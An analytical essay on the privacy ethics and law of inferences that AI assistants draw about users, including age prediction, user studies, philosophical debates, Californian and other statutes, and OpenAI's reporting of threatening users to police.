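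The purpose requirement is the easiest to satisfy. The restrictions exist to protect minors, so a user's age is plainly relevant. In an earlier post about its plans, OpenAI wrote that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. People can disagree with that ranking, but it is the kind of open justification the proposal asks for.

The same estimate can serve other purposes, however, and each needs its own justification, because an error rate that is tolerable for homework reminders may be far too high for controlling access to erotica. OpenAI also uses the estimate to keep advertising away from minors, and had planned to use it for an "adult mode" that would allow erotic content. By March 2026 the company had postponed that mode indefinitely, according to The Decoder.

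OpenAI says its age-prediction system is "not perfect" but gives no error rates in any of these documents. The best available figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which found that the system mistook minors for adults about 12 percent of the time, according to Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*. The Decoder puts the number of under-age users at roughly 100 million a week, so the error would affect about 12 million young people. The 12 percent figure predates the October changes, so the current rate may be lower.

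Nobody has published the share of adults whom the system mistakes for minors. Suppose a service has a billion users, of whom 100 million are under 18, and its system identifies 88 percent of the minors. If it also flags 5 percent of the adults, it will place 88 million minors and 45 million adults in the restricted version, so about a third of the people there will be adults. If it flags only 1 percent of the adults, their share falls to about 9 percent. OpenAI chooses the restricted version when it is unsure, which protects more teenagers but also restricts more adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults have been placed in it.

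An outside test found errors in the other direction. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which the American organisation Common Sense Media published in October 2026, used test accounts registered with an adult's age. ChatGPT was supposed to infer age from indirect signs, but over many days of testing it moved none of these accounts to the teenage version, even after the testers said they were 13 and it acknowledged this. The test took place before OpenAI announced the October improvements and used too few accounts to estimate an error rate. Even so, OpenAI has not published the evidence it would need to pass the third step.

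A user can look up her age category in her settings. If a new estimate moves an adult into the teenage version, OpenAI emails her and prompts her to verify her age. She can challenge the estimate by verifying her age through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. An adult who chooses the selfie may therefore be replacing OpenAI's inference with one that Persona draws from her face. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once she has verified it.

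In January OpenAI promised that users it had wrongly placed would "always" have a fast and simple way to confirm their age. By November its help page said that the availability of verification varied by account. Adults moved by a new age estimate can still verify at any time, but others have to check whether they have the option. Anyone can also email OpenAI to object to its use of data for age prediction.

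This procedure can correct the result, but the adult does not learn which signals caused the error, and she cannot argue that her conversation topics were a poor basis for judging her age. She also has to show her face or her passport to undo a guess she never asked for, which TechRadar reports some users consider an invasion of privacy. Wachter and Mittelstadt assumed that both sides benefit from accurate data, but OpenAI has less reason to worry about an adult in the restricted version than about a child outside it, so she bears the burden of correcting the mistake.

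Tech Policy Press asked how parents, regulators or teenagers could contest a wrong classification. The proposed right offers little to a teenager whom the system classifies as an adult, because she may be happy with the mistake. Adults will send OpenAI most of the complaints and proofs of age, so these are a poor sample for measuring how many minors the system misses. OpenAI would have to test the system on volunteers of known age, including teenagers whose parents agree, and tell a regulator how often it mistakes minors for adults and adults for minors.

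## Whether drawing a conclusion can itself violate privacy

Wachter and Mittelstadt count some inferences as invasions of privacy even if no decision follows from them. Philosophers disagree about whether merely drawing a conclusion can violate anyone's right. Several of their arguments depend on what people expect others to work out about them and which conclusions they mind. Two recent studies of AI users provide evidence on both questions.

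### Inferences that users accepted and rejected

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, published in May 2026, reports an experiment in which 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States uploaded their chat histories to a tool the researchers had built. The tool extracted facts from the messages, for example that a user had asked for help with a note requesting sick leave. It then combined these facts into inferences, for example that the user felt under pressure to work while ill, and linked each inference to the messages it was based on.

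Each participant rated 12 inferences, two in each of six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, habits, relationships and goals. Participants picked one inference per category, and the tool added the one it scored as most sensitive among the rest. For one participant, the tool produced only one inference about relationships, so the total was 215.

On average, participants were comfortable with the inferences (4.0 out of 5) and felt more interest than distress, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Errors bothered them far more than accurate conclusions did. They were uncomfortable with 15 of the 166 inferences they rated accurate (9 percent) and 22 of the 34 or so they rated inaccurate (about 65 percent). Some of the errors came from text that was not about the user. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail in it as a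 fact about the participant.

Participants were also less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them. The 23 surprising ones had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for the 12 unsurprising ones. One woman, reading that she might be socially isolated, said "Oh, my God, it knows." She did not dispute the conclusion, but she had not expected anyone to reach it from her conversations. Participants also thought that 23 of the accurate inferences were not worth the system having. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

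Participants were fairly comfortable with the AI company using the inferences to improve later conversations (3.75). They were much less comfortable with advertisers using them to target ads (2.58) or with outside tools using them to act on the user's behalf (2.34). Participants explained that they had chosen to deal with the AI company but not with the others. The researchers paired each recipient with a single use, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the recipient and how much to the use.

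Participants wanted to correct wrong inferences, keep some accurate ones from outsiders, and have those relevant to only one task expire. Several wanted the company to ask before sharing anything. The paper also proposes showing users each new inference with its evidence, so that they can reject it before the assistant relies on it. It acknowledges that this would take effort, and a heavy user might face hundreds of these requests.

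The eighteen participants were mostly enthusiastic users, and there were too few of them to show how common any of these reactions is. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, so ChatGPT might not draw the same ones.

### What people can foresee

If surprise makes an inference worse, it matters how well people can predict what a model will infer. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 240 American adults. Participants read short, invented online comments, each of which allowed a model to infer one of eight attributes, such as age, occupation or place of birth. They rated how likely it was that a model could infer each attribute. Participants spotted the right attribute 48 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for someone answering at random. They did best on location (67 percent) and worst on occupation (21 percent). Frequent users of chatbots did no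 better than occasional ones.

Participants then tried to rewrite each comment so that a model could no longer infer the attribute. They succeeded 28 percent of the time, while ChatGPT, given much the same instruction, succeeded 50 percent. In one comment, the writer mentioned "driving them around", and the model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed the phrase to giving people rides, which still revealed the occupation.

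People might do better with their own writing because they know which facts they want to hide, or worse because in ordinary use nobody tells them to look for clues.

Both studies can test factual assumptions in the moral arguments, such as the assumption that people know roughly what they reveal when they write. But they cannot establish whether an inference is morally right or wrong. A user may be comfortable with an inference only because she does not know how it could harm her, and a patient may hate a diagnosis that her doctor was right to make. A favorable average rating also does not amount to consent from a person who objects.

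### The Inference Principle

In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) defends what he calls the Inference Principle, which holds that anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Under this principle, a person who waives her privacy over some information also waives it over whatever others infer from that information.

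In one of Mainz's examples, Jones keeps boring his neighbour Tim with technical details about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data and discovers that owners of that type of truck usually vote Republican. He then has his computer calculate how Jones is likely to vote. Jones wanted to keep his politics private and had no idea that his truck revealed them, but Mainz thinks Tim has not violated Jones's privacy.

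Mainz gives two main reasons. The first borrows from Robert Nozick's theory of property, in which a distribution of goods is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point. Tim learned about the truck and obtained the public data legitimately, so Mainz finds it hard to see where a violation could have occurred. The second reason is that if drawing an inference could violate a right, then merely having a thought could violate one, which most philosophers deny. Judith Jarvis Thomson wrote in 1975 that a person can violate a man's privacy by looking at him or listening to him, but not by simply knowing something about him.

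The principle does not cover conclusions drawn from information obtained illegitimately, and Mainz accepts that companies have gathered much of their data that way. If Tim had asked about the truck only to discover Jones's politics, knowing that Jones would not see the connection, Tim might have obtained the information by deception. The principle also concerns only the right to privacy, so it may still be wrong to use an inference, for instance to manipulate a voter.

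The argument from Nozick has a weakness. It works only if inferring is itself a legitimate step, and this is what Mainz's opponents deny.

### Privacy that people did not mean to give up

Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, argue that people can waive their rights only intentionally. A driver who absent-mindedly leaves her keys in the car still owns the car. Similarly, they think, a person who makes one fact public keeps her right to privacy over what others can infer from it, if she did not realise they could infer it and would not have wanted it known. They imagine an actress, Annabel, who posts her DNA online to promote medical research, not realising that a specialist can tell from it that she has a rare genetic disorder. In their view, a researcher who works this out and tells the newspapers violates her privacy, even though she published the DNA herself.

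Rumbold and Wilson accept the awkward consequence that if Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party, he would infringe her privacy merely by trying to deduce her condition from her stories. But they hold that if a person cannot help drawing a conclusion, the duty not to draw it lapses, though the duty not to repeat it remains. They also allow that an infringement can be justified, as when someone realises that his sister has lost her job and tells the family so that they can help. In their view, the duty covers only information that one has reason to think the person wants to keep private.

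They use this last test to separate two kinds of research on Twitter posts. Looking for signs of flu is acceptable because few people hide a cold, but looking for suicidal thoughts is not. In 2014 the British charity Samaritans launched an app called Radar that scanned public tweets for signs of distress and alerted the writer's followers who had signed up, without telling the writer. The charity said that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public, but after protests it withdrew the app within nine days.

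Mainz objects that this view is too demanding. If Tim knew about the link between trucks and votes before he met Jones, and knew he couldn't help drawing the conclusion, he would have to put his fingers in his ears whenever Jones talked about his truck, even though Jones wants to tell him about it. Mainz also doubts that a waiver has to be intentional, because people sometimes communicate consent without meaning to. He adds that many people now know that companies draw inferences from what they share online.

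Wang and colleagues' study of users' foresight weakens this last point. A person can know that a company will infer something about her without knowing what, and the participants missed more than half of the attributes even when asked to look for them. Such general awareness is hard to see as agreement to every particular conclusion.

### Statistics and X-rays

*Don't Look* (Munch 2021) compares statistical inference with an X-ray. Most people would say that X-raying someone's safe to find out what is in it violates the owner's privacy. Munch argues that predicting the contents from statistics can violate it too. The obvious difference is that a statistical inference supports only a degree of confidence, as in "most people who do this are pregnant; she does this; so she is probably pregnant". This raises doubts similar to those about convicting people on statistics alone.

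Munch replies that we should ask why privacy matters. If privacy protects people against misuse of information, a probability of 0.85 can be enough to cause that harm, because an employer who wants to avoid hiring pregnant women does not need proof. If privacy gives people some control over how they present themselves, a confident guess can also take that control away. He calls this concern with other people's degrees of confidence "credal privacy".

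Mainz answers briefly that an X-ray is objectionable because it obtains information illegitimately, while a statistical inference may start from legitimately obtained information. But Munch asks why only the X-ray should be illegitimate if both methods reveal the same thing with similar reliability. Munch's argument is stronger, though it shows only that some statistical inferences can violate privacy. Which inferences violate privacy depends on why privacy matters, and Munch does not settle that question.

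### Whether a belief can wrong someone

Munch also argues that privacy may sometimes require people to suspend judgement about each other's affairs, though he grants that this depends on controversial assumptions about how far we control our beliefs. His suggestion is part of a wider debate about doxastic wronging, the idea that a belief can wrong the person it is about, even if the believer never acts on it.

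Basu's *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other* opens with a conference dinner where a diner, Jim, mistakes another guest for a waiter and demands his water. Jim's remark is rude, but on Basu's view the belief behind it can itself wrong the guest. We owe it to others to see them as persons, and we fail to do so when we hold a belief that reduces someone to a type.

Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, deny that a belief can itself wrong someone, though they begin with a case that seems to show it can. A recovering drinker stays sober at a party, but a colleague spills wine on her sleeve. Her partner smells the alcohol and believes that she is drinking again. The belief itself hurts her, and she may even expect an apology, although her partner had good evidence.

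Moral reasons seem to be the wrong kind of reason for a belief, which is a problem for Basu's side. As *How can beliefs wrong* (2020) explains, whether it would be morally wrong to believe something has no bearing on whether it is true. The partner can't treat the hurt that his suspicion would cause as evidence that she is sober. Enoch and Spectre also raise a problem about degrees of belief. If believing that she has been drinking wrongs her, being 85 percent confident of it presumably could too. Anyone who followed the evidence would then be at constant risk of wronging people.

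If only acts can wrong people, the partner does nothing wrong until he accuses her or searches the cupboards. On an intermediate view, he wrongs her if he chooses to dwell on the suspicion all evening. This view seems to fit the case best, because it explains why she might resent him even if he says nothing, without requiring him to ignore the smell.

### Conclusions that no human reads

Basu's account concerns what people owe one another, so it is hard to apply to the many inferences an assistant makes that no person ever sees. A program that retrieves the note "User is pregnant" to adjust a recipe probably has no beliefs in the relevant sense, and it is even less likely that it could owe the user respect. If someone on the provider's staff reads the note and believes it, the account applies to that person as it would to anyone else.

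Even if only acts can wrong people, as the opposing view holds, the provider can still wrong its users. Writing notes to a database and running a classifier over millions of chats are both acts that someone at the company decided on.

Two of Mainz's arguments are also weaker here. He appeals to the freedom to have thoughts, but a stored note is not a thought. His objection that Tim would have to block his ears assumes that Tim can't stop himself from drawing the inference. A provider can't easily prevent a model from connecting folic acid with nausea, but it can decide whether the assistant saves the inference.

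In a later paper, Munch considers a similar puzzle about surveillance. The US National Security Agency's PRISM programme could plausibly violate people's rights even though the agency left most of the data unexamined. This is puzzling if a loss of privacy means that someone learns a fact about you, because then it seems that nobody loses privacy until someone looks at the data. Munch proposes that the right to privacy protects against certain forms of inquiry. This proposal would distinguish a provider that searches all its users' chats for signs of pregnancy from an assistant that notices such a sign while answering a question, even if no employee reads either result.

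*Inquiry, the Alignment Challenge, the Risk View, and the Right to Privacy* rejects this account and argues that the puzzle has a simpler solution that also applies to other rights. The solution might work as it does for dangerous driving, where a drunk driver can wrong the people he endangers even if he hits nobody. A database of unread inferences similarly exposes users to the risk that someone will read it.

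### The cost of refusing to notice

People often want others to draw conclusions about them. Mainz points out that a doctor who must treat a patient also has a duty to form a belief about what is wrong with him. Munch quotes the philosopher James Rachels, who wrote in 1975 that a patient's health is the doctor's business because of the relationship between them. A user who asks an assistant about nausea makes her health its business, at least for that answer. If the assistant ignored her earlier questions about folic acid and recommended a remedy that is unsafe in pregnancy, the fact that she had never said she was pregnant would be a poor excuse.

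Some hints are half intentional. Rumbold and Wilson describe a person who leaves a diary about suicidal thoughts where a loved one may find it, partly by accident and partly in the hope that they will. They admit that their theory gives no clear answer in this case. A friend who found the diary and decided not to draw any conclusion would be giving privacy far too much weight. When a user gives such a hint, an assistant can ask how she is without repeating Radar's main fault, which was telling other people.

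An assistant can sometimes give the same help without deciding whether the user is pregnant, for instance by adding that certain remedies are unsuitable in pregnancy. But it can't add every warning that might apply to somebody, such as those for kidney disease or for dozens of other medicines, so it has to infer something about the user to choose which ones to include.

### The pregnancy example, from drawing to sharing

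Mainz's principle allows the assistant to conclude that the user is pregnant, because she typed the questions herself. For Rumbold and Wilson, the answer depends on what she meant to convey. If she left out the pregnancy because it seemed obvious, she has no complaint. If she was hiding it, the inference concerns something private, but the duty not to draw it may lapse because the model can hardly avoid the connection. For Munch, a probability of 0.85 would be enough to raise a privacy concern. Basu's worry hardly applies, since being thought pregnant is not demeaning, though being thought less serious about work as a result would be. Together, these arguments support drawing the inference to answer her much more than they support searching for pregnant users to sell them prams.

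Storing the inference needs a separate justification, because Mainz's principle covers only the act of inferring. The user's request for advice on nausea justifies using the conclusion that day, but not keeping a note that leads the assistant to mention the pregnancy months later, perhaps after a miscarriage. That risk supports the view of the participants who wanted some inferences to expire.

When the assistant writes "since you are pregnant", it tells nobody but the user, unless someone else can see her screen. The sentence may still unsettle her. But if the assistant silently adjusts its answers, she can't correct a wrong guess. One participant in the 2026 experiment wanted simply to reply that a mistaken inference was wrong. A tentative "if you might be pregnant" gives her that chance and is less of a shock.

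Sharing the inference is the hardest step to defend. Rumbold and Wilson's duty not to pass on private information still applies even if the duty not to infer it has lapsed. Mainz's principle does not permit the provider to tell an employer or an advertiser, and the participants' ratings suggest that many users would object. The user can have a stored note deleted, but that won't erase what her employer has already learned.

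If she was asking on behalf of her sister, the inference is about the sister, who typed nothing. Munch and Mainz discuss cases in which what one person shares reveals something about another in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*. In an earlier paper, Mainz saw no violation in such inferences, because people constantly draw conclusions about their friends' friends. On Rumbold and Wilson's view, the sister has a stronger complaint than the user because she has not waived anything.

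## California's statute, which names inferences as personal information

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 explicitly includes "inferences drawn" in its definition of personal information, the American term for personal data. Blanke (2022) identifies it as the first American statute to do so. A European user who finds "User is pregnant" among her ChatGPT memories relies instead on a general definition of personal data that doesn't mention inferences.

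The Act was partly a response to Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that obtained data on about 87 million Facebook users, inferred their politics, and targeted advertising at them during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In 2020 Californian voters approved amendments that added a right to correct inaccurate information and created a regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA). The Act protects California residents. It binds businesses above a certain size, such as those with annual revenue above about $25 million, but not government bodies or nonprofits.

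### The inference clause

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024) reprints the statute's definition of personal information in full. The definition covers any information that "relates to" a particular consumer or household, or that someone could reasonably link to one. Its examples include names, purchases, search history and location. They also include "inferences drawn from any of the information identified in this subdivision" if a business draws them "to create a profile about a consumer". The profile may reflect the consumer's preferences, attitudes and intelligence, among other traits.

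The Act also defines an inference as the derivation of "information, data, assumptions, or conclusions" from facts or another source. Because assumptions count, a provider cannot avoid the clause by calling the 0.85 in the pregnancy example a guess.

### The Attorney General's two conditions

The Act lets a consumer request the "specific pieces" of personal information that a business has collected about her. Kevin Kiley, a member of the state assembly, asked Attorney General Rob Bonta whether this right covers inferences that a business generated itself rather than collected from someone. Bonta and Lee (2022) concluded in *Opinion No. 20-303* that it does, unless the business can show that an exception applies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Attorney General Issues Opinion Interpreting "Inferences" Under CCPA* (2022) describes this as the office's first opinion on the Act. Courts do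 not have to follow such opinions but usually give them considerable weight.

Bonta and Lee point out that the right covers information collected "about" the consumer, which is wider than information collected from her. The wording does not fully settle whether this includes inferences a company makes itself, because the Act defines collecting as buying, gathering, obtaining, receiving or accessing information, and inferring something is none of these in the ordinary sense. But their reading, that such inferences are included, fits the purpose of the law much better. Otherwise a company that bought a pregnancy prediction would have to disclose it, while the company that made the prediction would not.

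In their view, an inference is personal information if it meets two conditions. The business must have drawn it from the kinds of information listed in the definition, which cover nearly everything a company might know about a person. The business must also use it to create a profile, by which they mean predicting "a salient consumer characteristic". Their examples include "married", "homeowner" and "likely voter".

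The profile condition excludes some inferences. Suppose a shop works out a customer's nine-digit zip code from her address and postal information, uses the code to deliver a parcel, and then deletes it. The shop would not have to disclose the code, because it has not predicted anything about what she is like.

### Public records and trade secrets

The Act excludes publicly available information, such as property records, from its definition of personal information. Bonta and Lee conclude that a business must still disclose an inference it draws from public records, though not the records themselves. If an assistant found a user's name in an online register of political donations and saved a note that he votes Republican, the user could request the note.

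*California AG's First CCPA Opinion Takes a Broad View of the Right* (Burstein and Schneider, 2022), a law-firm commentary, presents this as a generous reading, and a business could argue that it undermines the exemption. However, the register does not record how a donor votes. If inferences from public records were exempt, a company could assemble a detailed profile from public sources and keep all of it from the person it describes.

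Bonta and Lee distinguish a company's algorithm from its results. The algorithm may be a trade secret, and the Act does not require its disclosure, but the consumer is asking only for the results about her. Bonta and Lee leave open whether an inference could itself be a trade secret, noting that nobody had given the Attorney General a concrete example. A business that refuses a request on this ground must explain why, and calling the information "proprietary" is not enough. OpenAI would struggle to claim that the note "User is pregnant" is a trade secret, since it reveals almost nothing about how ChatGPT reached that conclusion.

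### The pregnancy example under the test

A stored memory meets both conditions. ChatGPT draws the note from the user's own messages and keeps it because a pregnancy should affect later answers. The note counts even if OpenAI stores it as a separate sentence rather than in a document called a profile, because Bonta and Lee treat an inference about a consumer's propensities as part of her profile as soon as the business makes it. The note also counts if she is not pregnant. They remark that incorrect or outdated inferences about pregnancy or addiction can be especially painful.

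A passing inference is harder to classify. Suppose the assistant infers that the user is probably pregnant, warns her about a nausea remedy, and saves nothing. The inference is used for only one request, as the zip code was, but it also predicts something important about her, which the zip code did not. It therefore satisfies the Attorney General's explanation of a profile, but it hardly fits the ordinary meaning of the word.

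Another part of the Act supports the ordinary meaning of "profile". It treats "short-term, transient use" of personal information as a legitimate business purpose if the business does not use the information to build a profile or alter the consumer's experience outside the current interaction. This suggests that legislators thought of a profile as something that outlasts a single exchange. On that reading, an assistant that keeps no record of the pregnancy after answering has not created a profile.

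The user might still rely on the general words at the start of the definition, since a conclusion that she is pregnant plainly relates to her and the examples that follow are not exhaustive. The provider could reply that this interpretation makes the words "to create a profile" redundant, because every inference about an identifiable person would already be covered. Courts try to avoid such interpretations. Both arguments are reasonable, and the opinion does not address the conflict between them.

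A safety score raises the same problem. The provider in the invoice example could say that the 0.9 score rates a conversation and is used for security, not marketing. But if the provider attaches the score to the man's account and checks it when he next asks about invoices, the score looks like a profile, even with only one entry, because it predicts his behaviour and affects how the provider treats him.

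EU law has no profile condition, so the *Nowak* test applies even if a provider built no profile. The two laws give the same result for stored memories. They differ on inferences that a system uses only once, but by the time a user requests access, there would usually be nothing left to disclose under either law.

Californian law also gives less protection than EU law does to sensitive information that could support an inference. A consumer can tell a business to limit its use of her health information, but only if the business processes it to infer characteristics about her. In *Lindenapotheke*, by contrast, the pharmacist's purpose made no difference.

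### Correction without deletion

The right to correction covers inaccurate information that a business maintains, so a user can use it to challenge a false note that she is pregnant. The right to deletion is narrower because it covers only information that a business has collected *from* the consumer. In *What We Don't Know They Know*, Holder (2020) argues that such wording complicates the whole Californian scheme by limiting certain rights to information that comes directly from the person.

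The user who is pregnant and wants to keep it private is therefore in a worse position than the user whom ChatGPT has misjudged. She can demand to see the note, but she cannot challenge it as inaccurate. She has a clear right to have her questions about folic acid deleted, but the provider could argue that this right does not cover the inference ChatGPT drew from them, because it never collected that inference from her. OpenAI lets all users delete saved memories, so the gap has little effect on them now. It would matter more for an inference that a provider stores elsewhere and does not let users manage.

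### Information inside an AI system

*Assembly Bill No. 1008*, which took effect on January 1, 2025, added a list of formats in which personal information can exist, from paper and vinyl records to "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". In *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, Mahoney (2024), the CPPA's deputy director of policy, recommended supporting the bill because it restated existing law. She cited Indiana University researchers who supplied names and email addresses of New York Times reporters through ChatGPT's programming interface and could then get such details back by asking questions. In her view, people can exercise their rights of access, correction and deletion over information in such a system as they can over information in a file.

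If OpenAI trained a model on a user's memories and the model could then tell a stranger that she was pregnant, the amendment would clearly apply. It is less clear how the amendment applies to a model that has no training data about her but can infer from her questions that she is pregnant, as it could for anyone else who typed them. Read literally, the amendment might mean that the model contains personal information about all of these people before they ask anything. A more sensible reading is that being able to infer a fact is different from containing it, and that no inference about her exists until she has asked her questions.

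The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2024), a think tank, warned before the bill became law that several ambiguities would probably need guidance from regulators. It urged California's authorities to discuss them with regulators abroad, since those in Europe were studying whether language models store personal data. Under the European Data Protection Board's opinion that December, the answer depends on how easily someone could extract the data, which is a more precise test than whether a system is "capable" of producing it.

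### Automated decisions and profiling

The CPPA's newest regulations, in force since January 1, 2026, mainly govern how businesses use their conclusions about people. According to Francis and Gluck (2025), in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*, the rules on automated decisions apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Businesses using such technology must notify people beforehand, explain on request how the system reached its result, and in many cases let people opt out. Those already using it have until January 1, 2027, to comply.

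Human review exempts a decision from these rules only if the reviewer can interpret the system's output, considers it alongside other relevant information rather than approving it unread, and has the authority to change the result.

The regulations define profiling broadly, as automated processing that evaluates or predicts matters such as a person's health, finances, preferences or reliability. But profiling on its own creates no duties. Earlier drafts also covered "extensive profiling", including profiling for behavioural advertising. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* links the change to concern about the AI industry, which Governor Gavin Newsom had urged the CPPA not to stifle. The agency explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that it wanted to simplify compliance "at this time" and might return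 to the subject.

As a result, the rules on automated decisions hardly affect ordinary use of an assistant. Leaving unpasteurised cheese out of a recipe is not a decision about healthcare, and the regulations expressly exclude advertising, so they do not restrict using an inferred pregnancy to choose ads for prams. In the invoice example, closing the man's account would also fall outside the five areas. The rules would apply if he had typed his questions into an assistant supplied by his employer and the employer's software had dismissed him because of the 0.9.

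The duty to assess risks covers more inferences. Before a business starts certain kinds of processing, it must weigh the risks against the benefits. One kind is processing sensitive personal information, which includes health information, so a provider whose assistant records pregnancies would probably need an assessment. Other kinds include inferring a worker's or student's traits from systematic observation, and inferring anyone's traits from their presence in a sensitive location. The agency's example of a location-based inference is using visits to clinics or food pantries to draw conclusions about the visitors.

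The assessment resembles the advance justification that Wachter and Mittelstadt propose, but the business conducts it largely in private, and the user never sees it. According to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), businesses must send the agency an attestation that they have done the required assessments, with summary information, by April 1, 2028. Francis and Gluck note that the routine submission omits the substance of the assessment, which the agency or the Attorney General has to request.

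### Washington and India

Washington's My Health My Data Act, which most businesses have had to follow since March 2024, is narrower than California's law but stronger on health. Its definition of consumer health data includes information that a business derives from non-health data to associate a person with a health condition, and expressly mentions inferences made by algorithms or machine learning. Holder recounts that the retailer Target compared purchases of about 25 products to estimate whether a customer was pregnant and when her baby was due. Under guidance from Washington's attorney general, a pregnancy prediction score of this kind is protected health data.

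The Washington law applies even if the business builds no profile. A business needs a person's consent to collect health data, and the law counts inferring as collecting, unless it needs the data to provide something she requested. An assistant could therefore infer that a user is pregnant to answer her question about nausea, but its provider would need her consent to reuse the inference for advertising. She could also have the inference deleted without showing that the provider collected it from her, and she could sue under the state's consumer protection law.

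India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 does not mention inferences. It defines personal data as any data about an identifiable individual, and its definition of data includes opinions, so a stored note about a pregnancy seems to qualify. The duty to keep data accurate applies only if the organisation is likely to use the data to make a decision that affects the person, or to disclose it to another organisation that determines how to process it. The rules published in November 2025 gave organisations 18 months to prepare for this duty.

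The Act does not require the effect on the person to be significant. A false note about a pregnancy could therefore trigger the duty if it led an assistant to withhold advice about a medicine, although this would probably not count as an automated decision under EU or Californian law. A false note that the assistant stored but was unlikely to use or share would not trigger the duty.

### Enforcement over inferred data

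If a business refuses a Californian's request for an inference, she cannot sue under the Act, which allows private lawsuits only over certain data breaches. She has to rely on the Attorney General or the CPPA to enforce it. In July 2025 the Attorney General announced a $1.55 million settlement with Healthline, a health information website, over data it had shared with advertisers. The data included the titles of articles readers had opened, some of which suggested a recent diagnosis.

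The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, has challenged inferences more directly, although no federal statute defines them as personal information. In January 2024 it took action against InMarket, a company that used people's movements to sort them into advertising groups such as "Christian church goers" and "wealthy and not healthy". That December it accused the data broker Gravy Analytics of unfairly selling inferences, drawn from location data, about people's medical decisions, political activities and religious views. The resulting order required Gravy Analytics to delete its historic location data and the products developed from it.

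None of these cases involved an AI assistant. To claim that selling the inferences was unfair, the FTC also had to allege that the sales were likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid. This would be easier to show if a provider sold a list of pregnant users than if its assistant only saved a note about one of them.

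## Chatbot threats reported to the police

When a provider concludes that a user may be about to hurt someone, it can tell the police, and the user may then be arrested. In June 2025 OpenAI considered referring a ChatGPT user in Canada to the police and decided not to. Eight months later that user carried out a mass shooting.

### The account that OpenAI closed

The shooting killed eight people in February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI staff had considered alerting the police. OpenAI gave its own account on February 26, when O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence.

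According to the letter, an automated system detected the account and human reviewers then examined it. They closed the account for breaking OpenAI's rules, but did not refer it to law enforcement because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

The decision about referral was harder. A reviewer can usually tell from a message whether it breaks a rule against violent content, but has to infer whether its writer will attack anyone, because even a writer who meant every word may never act. The letter does not describe the messages, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the warning signs were.

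OpenAI had changed its criteria by the time O'Leary wrote. It had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement "several months ago", and the new criteria covered users who pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria the company would refer the same account if it discovered it today. That is easier to say in hindsight, and the letter does not mention re-examining accounts closed under the old criteria.

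If a user doesn't state a target, a weapon or a date in the chat, reviewers have to infer the danger from something else, such as how often the user returns to the subject. The new criteria therefore let OpenAI report people based on inference alone. They might have led OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge user, but they will also lead it to report more people who would never have hurt anyone.

After OpenAI closed the account, the user returned to ChatGPT with a second one, which the company's system for detecting returning users missed. OpenAI found the second account after the perpetrator's name became public and gave it to the police. The company promised Solomon that it would improve that system, set up direct contacts with Canadian police, and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated checks. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the community that he was "deeply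 sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

A few days after the apology, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described the current procedure. Automated tools, including classifiers and reasoning models, look for signs of prohibited or harmful activity. Trained staff review a flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, close the account, or escalate the case for deeper investigation and a risk rating based on structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

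Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes an earlier version of the rule, which also required the threat to be imminent. That requirement fits the Tumbler Ridge case poorly, because reviewers who predicted an imminent attack in June 2025 would have been right about the person but eight months early. A company that wants to report such users has to stretch the meaning of "imminent" or drop the requirement.

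### The file on Darren Zhou

Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida, began writing to ChatGPT about his former girlfriend after she left him in March 2026. His messages turned into threats to rape and kill her. OpenAI made an emergency disclosure to the FBI, which passed the material to the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in May.

CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (2026) quotes the arrest warrant's description of the notification the police received. The notification included several of Zhou's sentences, one of which said that he would kill his ex-girlfriend before the end of the month. According to the notification, he had also admitted to devising a plan, which he called a murder-suicide, and was tracking her schedule. He had told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun.

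The police therefore had Zhou's own words and a summary of them. The logs contained only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies, according to a Palm Beach Post report quoted in Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*. A deputy who read the logs drew a new inference from the same words, seeing rehearsal and planning rather than "vague emotional outbursts". OpenAI's automated check had picked Zhou out from hundreds of millions of users, but the press accounts mention no safety score, and the check's rating does not appear to have been part of the case against him.

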